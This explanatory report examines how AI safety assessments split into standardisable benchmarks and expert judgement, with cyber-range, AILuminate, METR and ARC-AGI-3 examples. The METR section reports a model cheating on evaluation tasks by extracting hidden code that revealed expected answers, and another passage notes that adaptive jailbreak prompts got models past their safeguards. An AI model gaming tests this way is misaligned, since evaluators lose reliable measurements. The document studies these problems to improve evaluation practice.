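# Which AI safety assessments can be standardised into benchmarks and which require expert judgement

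## What is an AI safety assessment, and what does it mean to standardise one?

An AI safety assessment is any process that produces a claim about how dangerous an AI system is or how well its developer has contained the dangers. AI companies assess their own models before release, and government bodies, specialist private firms and specialist non-profits test some of the same models. Their claims differ considerably in kind, from "The model solved 22 of 40 hacking exercises" to "The model would give an attacker no meaningful help."

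Anyone who has the exercises and access to the model can check the first claim by running them again. A fixed test of this sort is a benchmark. The second claim calls for expert judgement, meaning that a qualified person draws a conclusion from evidence without an agreed rule for doing so, and two competent experts could disagree. Most assessments mix the two, and the mix affects how easily someone relying on the result can check it. A regulator can rerun a fixed test fairly easily, but to accept an expert's conclusion it needs either another expert to check it or a good deal of trust in the first.

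The terms used in AI safety assessment are not yet settled. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, writing that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". When it released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* that August, it was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. So it helps to start with what assessors do and define the terms afterwards.

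### Six steps from harm to decision

An assessor has to choose a harm, turn it into something observable, obtain the system's behaviour, score it, interpret the score and decide what to do. Suppose a company has finished training a language model and must decide whether to release it. The model writes good code, and some of the staff worry that it would help people break into computer systems. The outline of this example comes from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is too weak to add to cyber risk. The company and the numbers below are invented.

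"Cyberattacks" is too broad a harm to test for, so the company needs a threat model, which is a stated account of who could cause harm with or through the system, and by what steps. In one that Goemans and colleagues use, an AI model raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and that person finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. A regulator could standardise the choice of threat models by publishing a list that every developer must cover. Without such a list, the company asks security specialists which attackers worry them most. The list could include conventional attacks, which people can enumerate from past experience, but not kinds of attack that do not exist yet. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release.

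Next the company needs something it can observe. It cannot have the model attack a real power grid, so it picks forty "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver proves a break-in by finding a string of text hidden in a target computer. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes using this format extensively. The assessment assumes that the exercises are a fair substitute for real attacks. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A rule could specify the exercises that everyone must use, but someone would still have to judge that they resemble real attacks.

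Some harms split into several observable things at this step. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of misinformation. Testers can check factual accuracy from the model's output alone, but they need a study with human participants to find out whether people believe the output. To find out how it spreads, they need to study the wider systems in which people use the model. A company that measures only accuracy is choosing which part of the harm to assess, perhaps without realising it.

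Someone then has to get the model to perform, which evaluators call elicitation. This makes a large difference, since the same model may fail an exercise with one prompt and solve it with another. A strict rule would give every model the same prompt, the same tools and one attempt. Alternatively, the company could give a skilled engineer two weeks with the model and report the best result she gets. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators always to hold the scoring constant across models. How far to standardise the prompting depends on the question, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do.

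Rules can also constrain the engineer's judgement without replacing it. Under the same guidance, evaluators should tune their prompts on one set of items and report results on a separate set. The suggested starting point is to keep back 20 to 30 percent of the items for the final run, so a company that wants forty exercises for that run would need about 160 in total.

Scoring the exercises takes no skill, because a short program can check whether the model's answer matches the flag. If the company also asks the model for a written plan of attack, there is no string to match. Either an expert reads the plan or the company uses a model grader, which is an AI model that scores another model's output against written criteria. The AI Security Institute calibrates its graders against scores from human experts, so the automatic scores still depend partly on human judgement.

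The model solves 22 of the 40 exercises. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim notes that even a score of 90 percent has no clear meaning by itself, and that a comparison with human scores only helps if one knows which humans took the test and how long they had. The company pays a group of cybersecurity apprentices to do the same exercises, and they average 26. A rule fixed in advance might treat any score below that average as evidence that the model cannot do an apprentice's work. An expert might object that the model works faster than any apprentice and never gets tired or, conversely, that real networks are messier than exercises. The AI Security Institute eventually wants to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, but it also holds that nobody can translate test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling.

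The company still has to decide whether to release the model. Many developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. A threshold can turn the release decision into a rule that a model scoring above it is not released. Goemans and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a normative question that depends partly on the system's benefits, and they keep their own threshold qualitative because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Setting a threshold therefore still requires a value judgement, but whoever sets it makes that judgement before seeing the score, which gives some protection against a company talking itself into a release.

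A company can standardise some steps of an assessment and leave others to judgement. It might fix the prompting and the scoring and leave everything else to its staff, in which case outsiders could reproduce the 22 but not the decision to release. Or it could let experts attack the model however they liked, but commit to blocking the release if any break-in worked. The useful question is which steps have a rule. Published guidance is thinner on the later steps. The International Network's document covers everything from the objective of a test to scoring and debugging, but puts the interpretation of results out of scope.

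### Benchmarks, red teams, safety cases and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed procedure and scoring rule, so that different people can test different systems and compare results. In the example, the benchmark is the forty exercises, the instructions for running them, and the rule that each flag earns one point.

In red teaming, people or systems act as adversaries in an open-ended search for failures. The company might give three professional hackers two weeks with the model and a replica of a water utility's network, and the findings would depend partly on which hackers it chose.

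A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company's safety case would start from the claim that releasing the system adds no unacceptable cyber risk, then work down through the threat models to the benchmark score and the red team's report.

In an external audit, an independent party uses stated criteria to judge whether the evidence supports a claim. The auditor might check that staff ran the exercises as described, that nobody tuned the model on the forty exercises the company reported, and that the safety case's conclusion follows from its evidence.

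These four kinds of assessment can't be neatly ordered by how much judgement they require, because a single kind can be more or less scripted. For example, the AI Security Institute distinguishes two forms of red teaming. In one, experts follow well-defined steps in a given scenario. In the other, they start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Results from even the scripted form are hard to compare across models, because testers usually run each scenario only once.

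How far to standardise safety cases is disputed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and they object to a proposal that AI regulators turn good safety arguments into hard standards. They see safety cases as part of a style of regulation that sets goals and leaves the developer to argue that it has met them for a particular system in a particular setting. They argue that fixed rules would defeat this purpose, and they warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do. The template of Goemans and colleagues only partly standardises the safety case, because it fixes the structure of the argument and leaves the developer to supply the evidence. A shared structure makes it easier to see where two developers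 disagree, but it cannot show that either is right. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument and explicitly warns that such a structure may not be sound even for near-term systems.

### Three meanings of "standardised"

People who call a test standardised may mean that its procedure is fixed, that different testers get the same result, or that people agree on what the result means. These meanings are easy to mix up, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI testing.

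The procedure is the easiest part to standardise. The company writes down its exercises, prompts, tools, time limits and scoring rule so that anyone can follow them. A recent public example is a NIST programme that tests models on previously unseen data, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Two laboratories running the same test may still get different numbers. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and Manheim lists other things that can change between runs of what looks like the same test, including the exact version of the model and the software around it. The International Network adds that outputs vary even when testers set the randomness to zero, and that two hosting providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities. If the written procedure doesn't specify the provider, two laboratories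 could both follow it faithfully and one could get 22 while the other gets 17. Laboratories can deal with much of this variation by doing more runs, keeping better records and reporting error bars that reflect the real uncertainty.

Running the test more times does not help people agree on what a score means. Suppose ten laboratories test the model and all get 22. One finds the score reassuring because the apprentices did better. Another finds it alarming because a criminal could run a thousand copies of the model overnight. They disagree about the danger, so the test has the first two kinds of standardisation but lacks the third.

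Weidinger and colleagues make a related distinction between whether a measurement is consistent and whether it generalises outside the test, and they use the history of the thermometer to show how a field achieves both. Early thermometers gave divergent readings, so their makers looked for a reliable liquid. Further attempts at calibration then changed how people understood temperature, and the instrument and the concept improved together over a long time. AI benchmarks get much less time, since their makers expect many of them to become far less useful within months.

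People sometimes agree on what a result means even when the assessment followed no fixed procedure. If a red teamer with no security training used the model to take over the replica water utility in an afternoon, few people would dispute that this mattered, even though nobody could have written down her method in advance. But her result could not be compared with others, and we would learn little from a failed attempt, because a more inventive person might have succeeded.

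The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires more of model evaluations than a fixed procedure. The International Network notes that they must demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity, the last of which means that the results must hold under real-world conditions.

### Testing and inspection in ISO/IEC 17000

Other industries have long used this mixture, and their standards define terms for it. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something, such as a lift, a laboratory or a management system, meets stated requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define its vocabulary in ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). They define testing as the "determination of one or more characteristics" of an object according to a procedure. Inspection means examining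 the object and determining whether it conforms with detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement", with general ones.

The difference depends largely on how the requirement is written. "The model must solve fewer than 26 of these 40 exercises under this protocol" is a detailed requirement. Testing shows that the model solved 22, and comparing 22 with 26 takes no expertise. "The model must not give meaningful help to an attacker" is a general requirement. The score of 22 is relevant, but someone has to judge whether the model conforms. According to Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, general requirements are many and variable, and an inspector cannot check them against a single reference document, so a technician competent in the sector evaluates the object as a whole.

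Inspection in this sense is an established trade with its own standard, ISO/IEC 17020, which sets requirements for the bodies that carry it out. A new edition appeared in 2026, and *Specific Accreditation Guidance ISO IEC 17020 2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from the Australian accreditation body NATA, goes through the changes clause by clause. ISO/IEC define accreditation as attesting that a body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. Where no rule can settle the conclusion, accreditation therefore provides a kind of standardisation by vetting the assessor without prescribing the judgement.

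The two activities are less distinct than their definitions suggest. ISO/IEC allow test reports to include opinions and interpretations, and allow assessors to choose samples by professional judgement. They also define review and decision as separate activities that follow testing or inspection, like the last two steps in the example, so even in a mature industry people still have to review a test result and make a decision.

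The AI safety field has not yet agreed on what makes an inspector competent, or on the general requirements a competent inspector would apply. Before it took its present name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It offered its own results as a snapshot of what a system could do and where it was vulnerable.

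## What conditions must an assessment meet to become a benchmark?

A good benchmark needs more than a fixed procedure, which almost any test can have. People who want to rely on the score must also agree on the construct, the property that the test's makers want to measure. The test items must come from a defined population of situations, and different assessors must apply the scoring rule in the same way. The test must stay useful as models improve, and its score must have a known link to real-world harm.

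AI safety tests rarely meet all five conditions, but two come fairly close. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated network attack that has a very clear scoring rule. AILuminate, from the non-profit industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbot responses in an unusually well-defined set of situations.

### An agreed construct

Most people would accept that a model can write database queries if its queries return the right rows. It is much harder to say what would show that a model is harmless, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

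To find out how often benchmark makers run into this problem, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. These papers were selected from 46,114 that appeared at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, using a search, screening by a language model, and manual checks by 29 experts. For each paper, an expert recorded how the makers defined what they were measuring, how they chose and scored the tasks, and what evidence they gave for their claims.

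About 78 percent of the papers defined what they measured, but in nearly half of those cases the reviewers judged that the concept had several competing definitions or no clear one. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, and "harmlessness" is one of the reviewers' examples. Alignment benchmarks made up only 8 percent of the sample, so the percentages describe language-model testing in general better than they describe safety testing.

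One way to get agreement is to write a definition and ask everyone to use it. MLCommons did this through a working group that anyone could join. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting twelve hazard categories and describes acceptable and unacceptable responses for each. The categories include violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, privacy and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine. A chatbot may give information about violent crimes, for instance, but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. A response counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

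Someone who would have chosen different definitions can still apply these. That is weaker than agreeing that the definitions are right, but it is enough to run a test. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the team followed American cultural norms and held no public comment period, so a regulator in another country might reasonably want different definitions.

Safety benchmarks often aren't grounded in any external source. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 79 tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. They classified the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as indicating trends.

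### A defined population of situations

A benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and how they are chosen limits what the score can show. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers. Only 7 percent of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed relied entirely on random sampling from a defined set of tasks, and 12 percent relied entirely on data that was easily available.

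A model that passes every test in a sample can still have a failure rate above zero. Suppose a company sends its model 300 requests for help with an attack and the model refuses all of them. If the model fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is therefore at most about 1 percent, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

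In general, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bound the rate at one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even a bound of 1 percent allows up to 10,000 failures if the model receives a million such requests.

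The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so ten requests with thirty paraphrases of each would give much weaker evidence than 300 unrelated requests. The bound also applies only to the population from which the company drew its requests, so if all 300 were in English, it does not cover requests in Hindi.

AILuminate draws its prompts from a better-defined population than most safety tests do. Its makers commissioned three suppliers to write prompts spread evenly over the twelve hazards and over two kinds of user, those who ask for harmful material outright and those who know a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons then drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each. Developers practise on one set, and the other is used for official grading.

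AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1 percent of responses violate the standard. By the rule of three, a model with no violations on the 1,000 prompts for one hazard has a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.3 percent on its violation rate, so even a perfect result would not demonstrate a rate below 0.1 percent for that hazard. No violations on all 12,000 prompts would give a bound of about 0.025 percent, well below the threshold. Both bounds are somewhat optimistic, because the suppliers could write some prompts as variants of others.

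The larger gap is that neither kind of user is an expert attacker. In an exploratory study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under attack and raised their success rate from 8 percent to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds. MLCommons has since built a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack than in ordinary use. A good AILuminate grade is therefore evidence about how a model handles fairly unsophisticated users, and a company worried about determined criminals would need other evidence.

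AILuminate's makers could at least list the hazards they wanted to cover. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, and that just two test for failures nobody has anticipated. A fixed test probably can't find such failures, because its designers can't sample from failures they haven't thought of, so finding them takes red teaming.

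### A scoring rule on which assessors agree

Suppose two people each read the same 100 outputs from a model and mark every one safe or unsafe.

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Rater A: safe** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 outputs, which sounds good, but they would have agreed on many of them by luck. Each rater marks 30 percent of outputs unsafe. If both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would both have said "unsafe" 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both "safe" 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), for a chance agreement of 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually filled:

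κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these raters got about halfway.

Both raters would report that 30 percent of the model's outputs are unsafe, even though they disagree about a fifth of all outputs. That disagreement may be acceptable if the company only wants to compare two models, but it is a problem if the company wants to know which outputs to block.

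Rare failures make high agreement even less informative. If the raters agree on one unsafe output and 95 safe ones, and disagree on the other four, with each rater calling two of them unsafe, their raw agreement is 0.96. But chance agreement is 0.94, and kappa falls to about 0.31. Safety testers often face this problem because most commercial models have had safety training and rarely produce unsafe responses. Readers therefore learn very little from a raw agreement rate reported on its own.

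Experts do not necessarily agree more often than the two raters in the example. When second reviewers independently coded 46 of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review, the average kappa was 0.524, almost the same as in the example. The reviewers used a different version, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which calculates chance agreement as if every category were equally likely. The raters in the example would score 0.60 on that version, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, specialists with a shared codebook often read the same paper differently, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single percentage from the review.

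Benchmark makers can raise agreement among raters by writing narrower rules. AILuminate's guidelines tell raters to judge medical, legal, financial and electoral responses only on whether they contain advice and whether they carry a disclaimer, and to ignore whether the advice appears to be true. Almost anyone can spot a disclaimer, so this rule probably produces much better agreement than asking raters whether medical advice is good. But it also allows a chatbot to pass when its advice is dangerously wrong.

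In AILuminate, three people label each response in a small sample, and the majority decides. MLCommons uses these labels to tune a group of model graders that score the remaining responses. Ghosh and colleagues wanted this automatic evaluator to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, and as a result it wrongly flags many safe ones. They consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and the error band around a result can span more than one grade. For its later jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons lists evaluator error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

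Scoring is far easier when success leaves a physical or digital trace, as it does in AISI's simulated attack, "The Last Ones". According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack takes place on a network of four subnets and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones and describes the final objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. Two assessors would have little to disagree about, because they only need to check whether the model got the data out.

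AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

Results can vary between runs even when everyone agrees on what happened in each one. For 3 successes in 10 independent attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying success rate is about 11 to 60 percent (using Wilson's method). For 6 in 10, it is about 31 to 83 percent. The intervals overlap a lot, and Fisher's exact test for the difference gives a p-value of about 0.37, so these runs alone do not show that the newer version is better. AISI has other evidence that it is, because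 the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows the same noise on a smaller scale. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. A difference of one run is too small to support a conclusion.

More runs would narrow these intervals, but only for this particular network. Ten attempts at one simulation show how the model behaves on that simulation, but much less about how it would do on other companies' networks. Largely for this reason, AISI treats comparisons from its simulations as weaker evidence than comparisons from its larger collection of short exercises. The Last Ones therefore does very well on scoring but fairly badly on sampling.

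### Stability as models change

A benchmark lets people compare this year's model with last year's, provided their scores can still differ. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to challenge models for years are saturated within months, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his company's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI red teaming and so has an interest in saying that benchmarks are inadequate, but AISI has a similar problem with its own tests.

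AISI uses its short exercises to estimate the longest task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. Only six of the exercises would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Because both models fail so rarely on these exercises, AISI can say little about how much longer a task would have to be before they could no longer complete it reliably.

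For these results, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It allows up to 100 million on The Last Ones. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the estimate. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but AISI says that the results understate what the models can do. They are therefore more useful for tracking a trend than for judging what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

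A saturated test can also make a large difference between models look small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that an April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. The benchmarks that people first used to compare the two were nearly saturated, so the gap was hard to see until newer, harder tests came out.

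Models can also score better on a test without becoming safer, because the test items have leaked into their training data or because developers have tuned them to the test. MLCommons guards against this by keeping the official prompts confidential and holding others in reserve, so that it can rotate them in and check for overfitting. It also keeps the exact make-up of its automatic evaluator secret, because a developer could otherwise use the evaluator as a filter and get a perfect score with an imperfect model. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the official test, but they can download a tenth of the practice set and ask for the rest.

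AILuminate's grades change over time for a different reason. All except "Excellent" depend on how a model compares with a reference system. MLCommons builds this reference from the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, using the worse of their two scores. A model earns "Very Good" with at most half the reference's rate of violations, "Good" with up to one and a half times that rate, and "Poor" with three times or more.

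Suppose the reference violates the standard in 2 percent of responses and a company's model does so in 1.8 percent, which earns the model a "Good". If small open models improve and the reference rate drops to 0.5 percent, the model becomes "Poor" without any change in its behaviour, because its rate is now 3.6 times the reference. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and see this as a way of raising standards, which seems reasonable for a buyer choosing between products. A regulator who wants to know whether models in general have become safer should look at the underlying percentages. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system has met the fixed requirement for "Excellent" on either the original benchmark or the jailbreak version.

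### A known link between score and harm

The hardest condition to meet is usually that scores reflect the severity of harm. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to harm. Of the 210 safety benchmarks, 166 rely mainly or solely on pass–fail rates, which give a rude remark and a recipe for a nerve agent the same weight if both count as failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels used.

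A benchmark can get closer to measuring harm by accounting for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate by the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On one benchmark, Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. These categories made up about 0.05 and 0.14 percent of real requests, which gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request and seven unrefused hate or toxicity requests per 100,000 queries. Weighting by frequency therefore widens the gap between the categories from about twofold to about sixfold. The result is still a measure of exposure and doesn't capture what happened to anyone who received a response.

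Yu and colleagues estimate expected liability for copyright infringement by multiplying five numbers, only one of which comes from a benchmark: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6 percent of the time. They assume the other four: about 1 percent of queries are relevant attempts to get round the model's safeguards, 0.2 percent of infringements lead to litigation, the platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and a typical award is about $31,600. The result is an expected liability on the order of $10,000 a year. They present this as an illustration rather than a prediction, and the figure could be a hundred or a thousand times higher for a larger platform or with more severe awards.

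Two models with the same score can also have very different consequences. The same authors tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a "good" response 12.5 percent of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they put its platform's share of use at 59 percent and Claude's at 3 percent. The estimate rests on several assumptions about how teenagers use chatbots, and it does not count actual injuries. But it shows that testing a model on its own cannot establish how its score relates to harm, because that depends partly on who uses the model and for what.

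For copyright, assessors can at least use court records. For rare and severe harms, such as an attack on a power grid, they have little history from which to estimate the other numbers in the chain, so they have to argue from the resemblance between the test and the real situation.

AISI is careful about what it concludes from The Last Ones. It concluded from Mythos Preview's success that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the simulation has no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI plans to add both active defenders and penalties.

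Failure can be harder to interpret than success. The earlier version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure does not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop AILuminate's hazard categories to assess the risk of actual harm. They use "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm and "risk" to mean the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. A grade of "Good" means that a model breaks AILuminate's written standard about as often as the reference system does.

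### What NIST's draft guidance covers

NIST's voluntary draft guidance from January 2026, AI 800-2, covers the parts of this problem that evaluators can most easily control. It has sections on defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models and AI agents.

NIST's companion report, AI 800-3, analyses benchmark scores with generalised linear mixed models, which can treat test questions as a sample from a larger set and account for differences in their difficulty. NIST tried this method on 22 AI models and three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques. Such methods are needed, since Bean and colleagues found that only 16 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or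 statistical tests to compare results. But they can't resolve disagreement over what a construct means or establish how a score relates to harm.

AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, so it excludes red teaming and studies of how people behave when they use a model. NIST expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. The International Network's best-practice guide (NAAIMES, 2026) also excludes red teaming. It refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for problems specific to testing agents, such as setting up an isolated environment.

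NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but suggests they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It also asked for public comment on when such benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation, so it had apparently not settled the question.

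## How much judgement is contained in a benchmark score?

Whoever writes a benchmark makes several judgements before anyone runs it. They pick the tasks, write the answer key, and decide which software the model may use and what happens if it breaks the rules. Testers can then apply these choices mechanically, but a reader who sees only the score cannot tell what those choices were.

For some results from 2026, the testers also reported what they would have found under a different choice, which shows how much the choices matter. These results come from capability tests, where the right answer should be fairly easy to identify.

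### GPT-5.6 Sol and the rule on cheating

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means that the model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human ten hours, however long the model itself takes. AISI makes a similar estimate of the longest task a model can reliably complete, but uses a success rate of 80 percent. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, records how consistently it finishes each one, and calculates the time horizon from the results.

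GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how it treated the runs that involved cheating.

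| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The three estimates are for the same model, yet the highest is about 24 times the lowest and lies far outside the confidence interval for the usual rule. That interval assumes the rule is already chosen, so it leaves out how much the estimate depends on that choice.

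An example shows why the rule has such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person about 11 hours. It solves five honestly, cheats on four and fails one. Its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 83 percent if the tester discards those runs, and 90 percent if cheating counts as success. Under the first rule, the model's horizon is 11 hours. Under the other two, it must be longer, and the tester has to extrapolate if the test has few longer tasks. METR considers 270 hours well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements.

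Each rule has some merit. A model that copies the expected answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, which is a good reason to count the run as a failure, but this may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly. Someone who worries about models getting round restrictions might count a successful exploit as an ability in its own right, although stealing an answer is poor evidence that a model could do several weeks of engineering. Discarding the runs can bias the result, even though it looks neutral. It left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and if the model cheats mainly when honest work is hard, the remaining sample is too easy.

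This is a choice about scoring, one of the six steps from harm to decision, but it can't be separated from how the testers obtain the behaviour. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Someone also has to notice the cheating, or the run counts as a success.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR drew on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its interpretation was an expert judgement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the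 evaluation as formal oversight.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents the task, carries out the model's actions and determines what information the model keeps between actions. Choosing a harness is part of the third step, obtaining the system's behaviour.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. The games come without instructions, but humans can solve all of them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations, using features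 that OpenAI designed for its own models.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how hard the model reasons, so the fuller results give a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

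At maximum effort, the choice of harness changes the score by about 36 points. Effort has a large effect on the score with the Standard harness and almost none with the other. A tester who used only the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5 percent and could still have described the procedure accurately.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter result is often more relevant to a safety assessment, because an attacker would use whatever tools worked best. If a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that scored above 80 percent on some dangerous task, then with a gap like this one, the choice of harness would determine whether the promise applied.

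People easily lose track of these conditions when they repeat a score. OpenAI cited the 99.9 percent when it launched the model. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports then compared this figure with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same mistake in its own coverage.

### Errors in the test items

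A test can also contain faulty tasks, because task writers may choose the wrong thing to observe at the second step or write a wrong answer key at the fourth. Neither METR's three estimates nor ARC Prize's two scores would reveal such a mistake.

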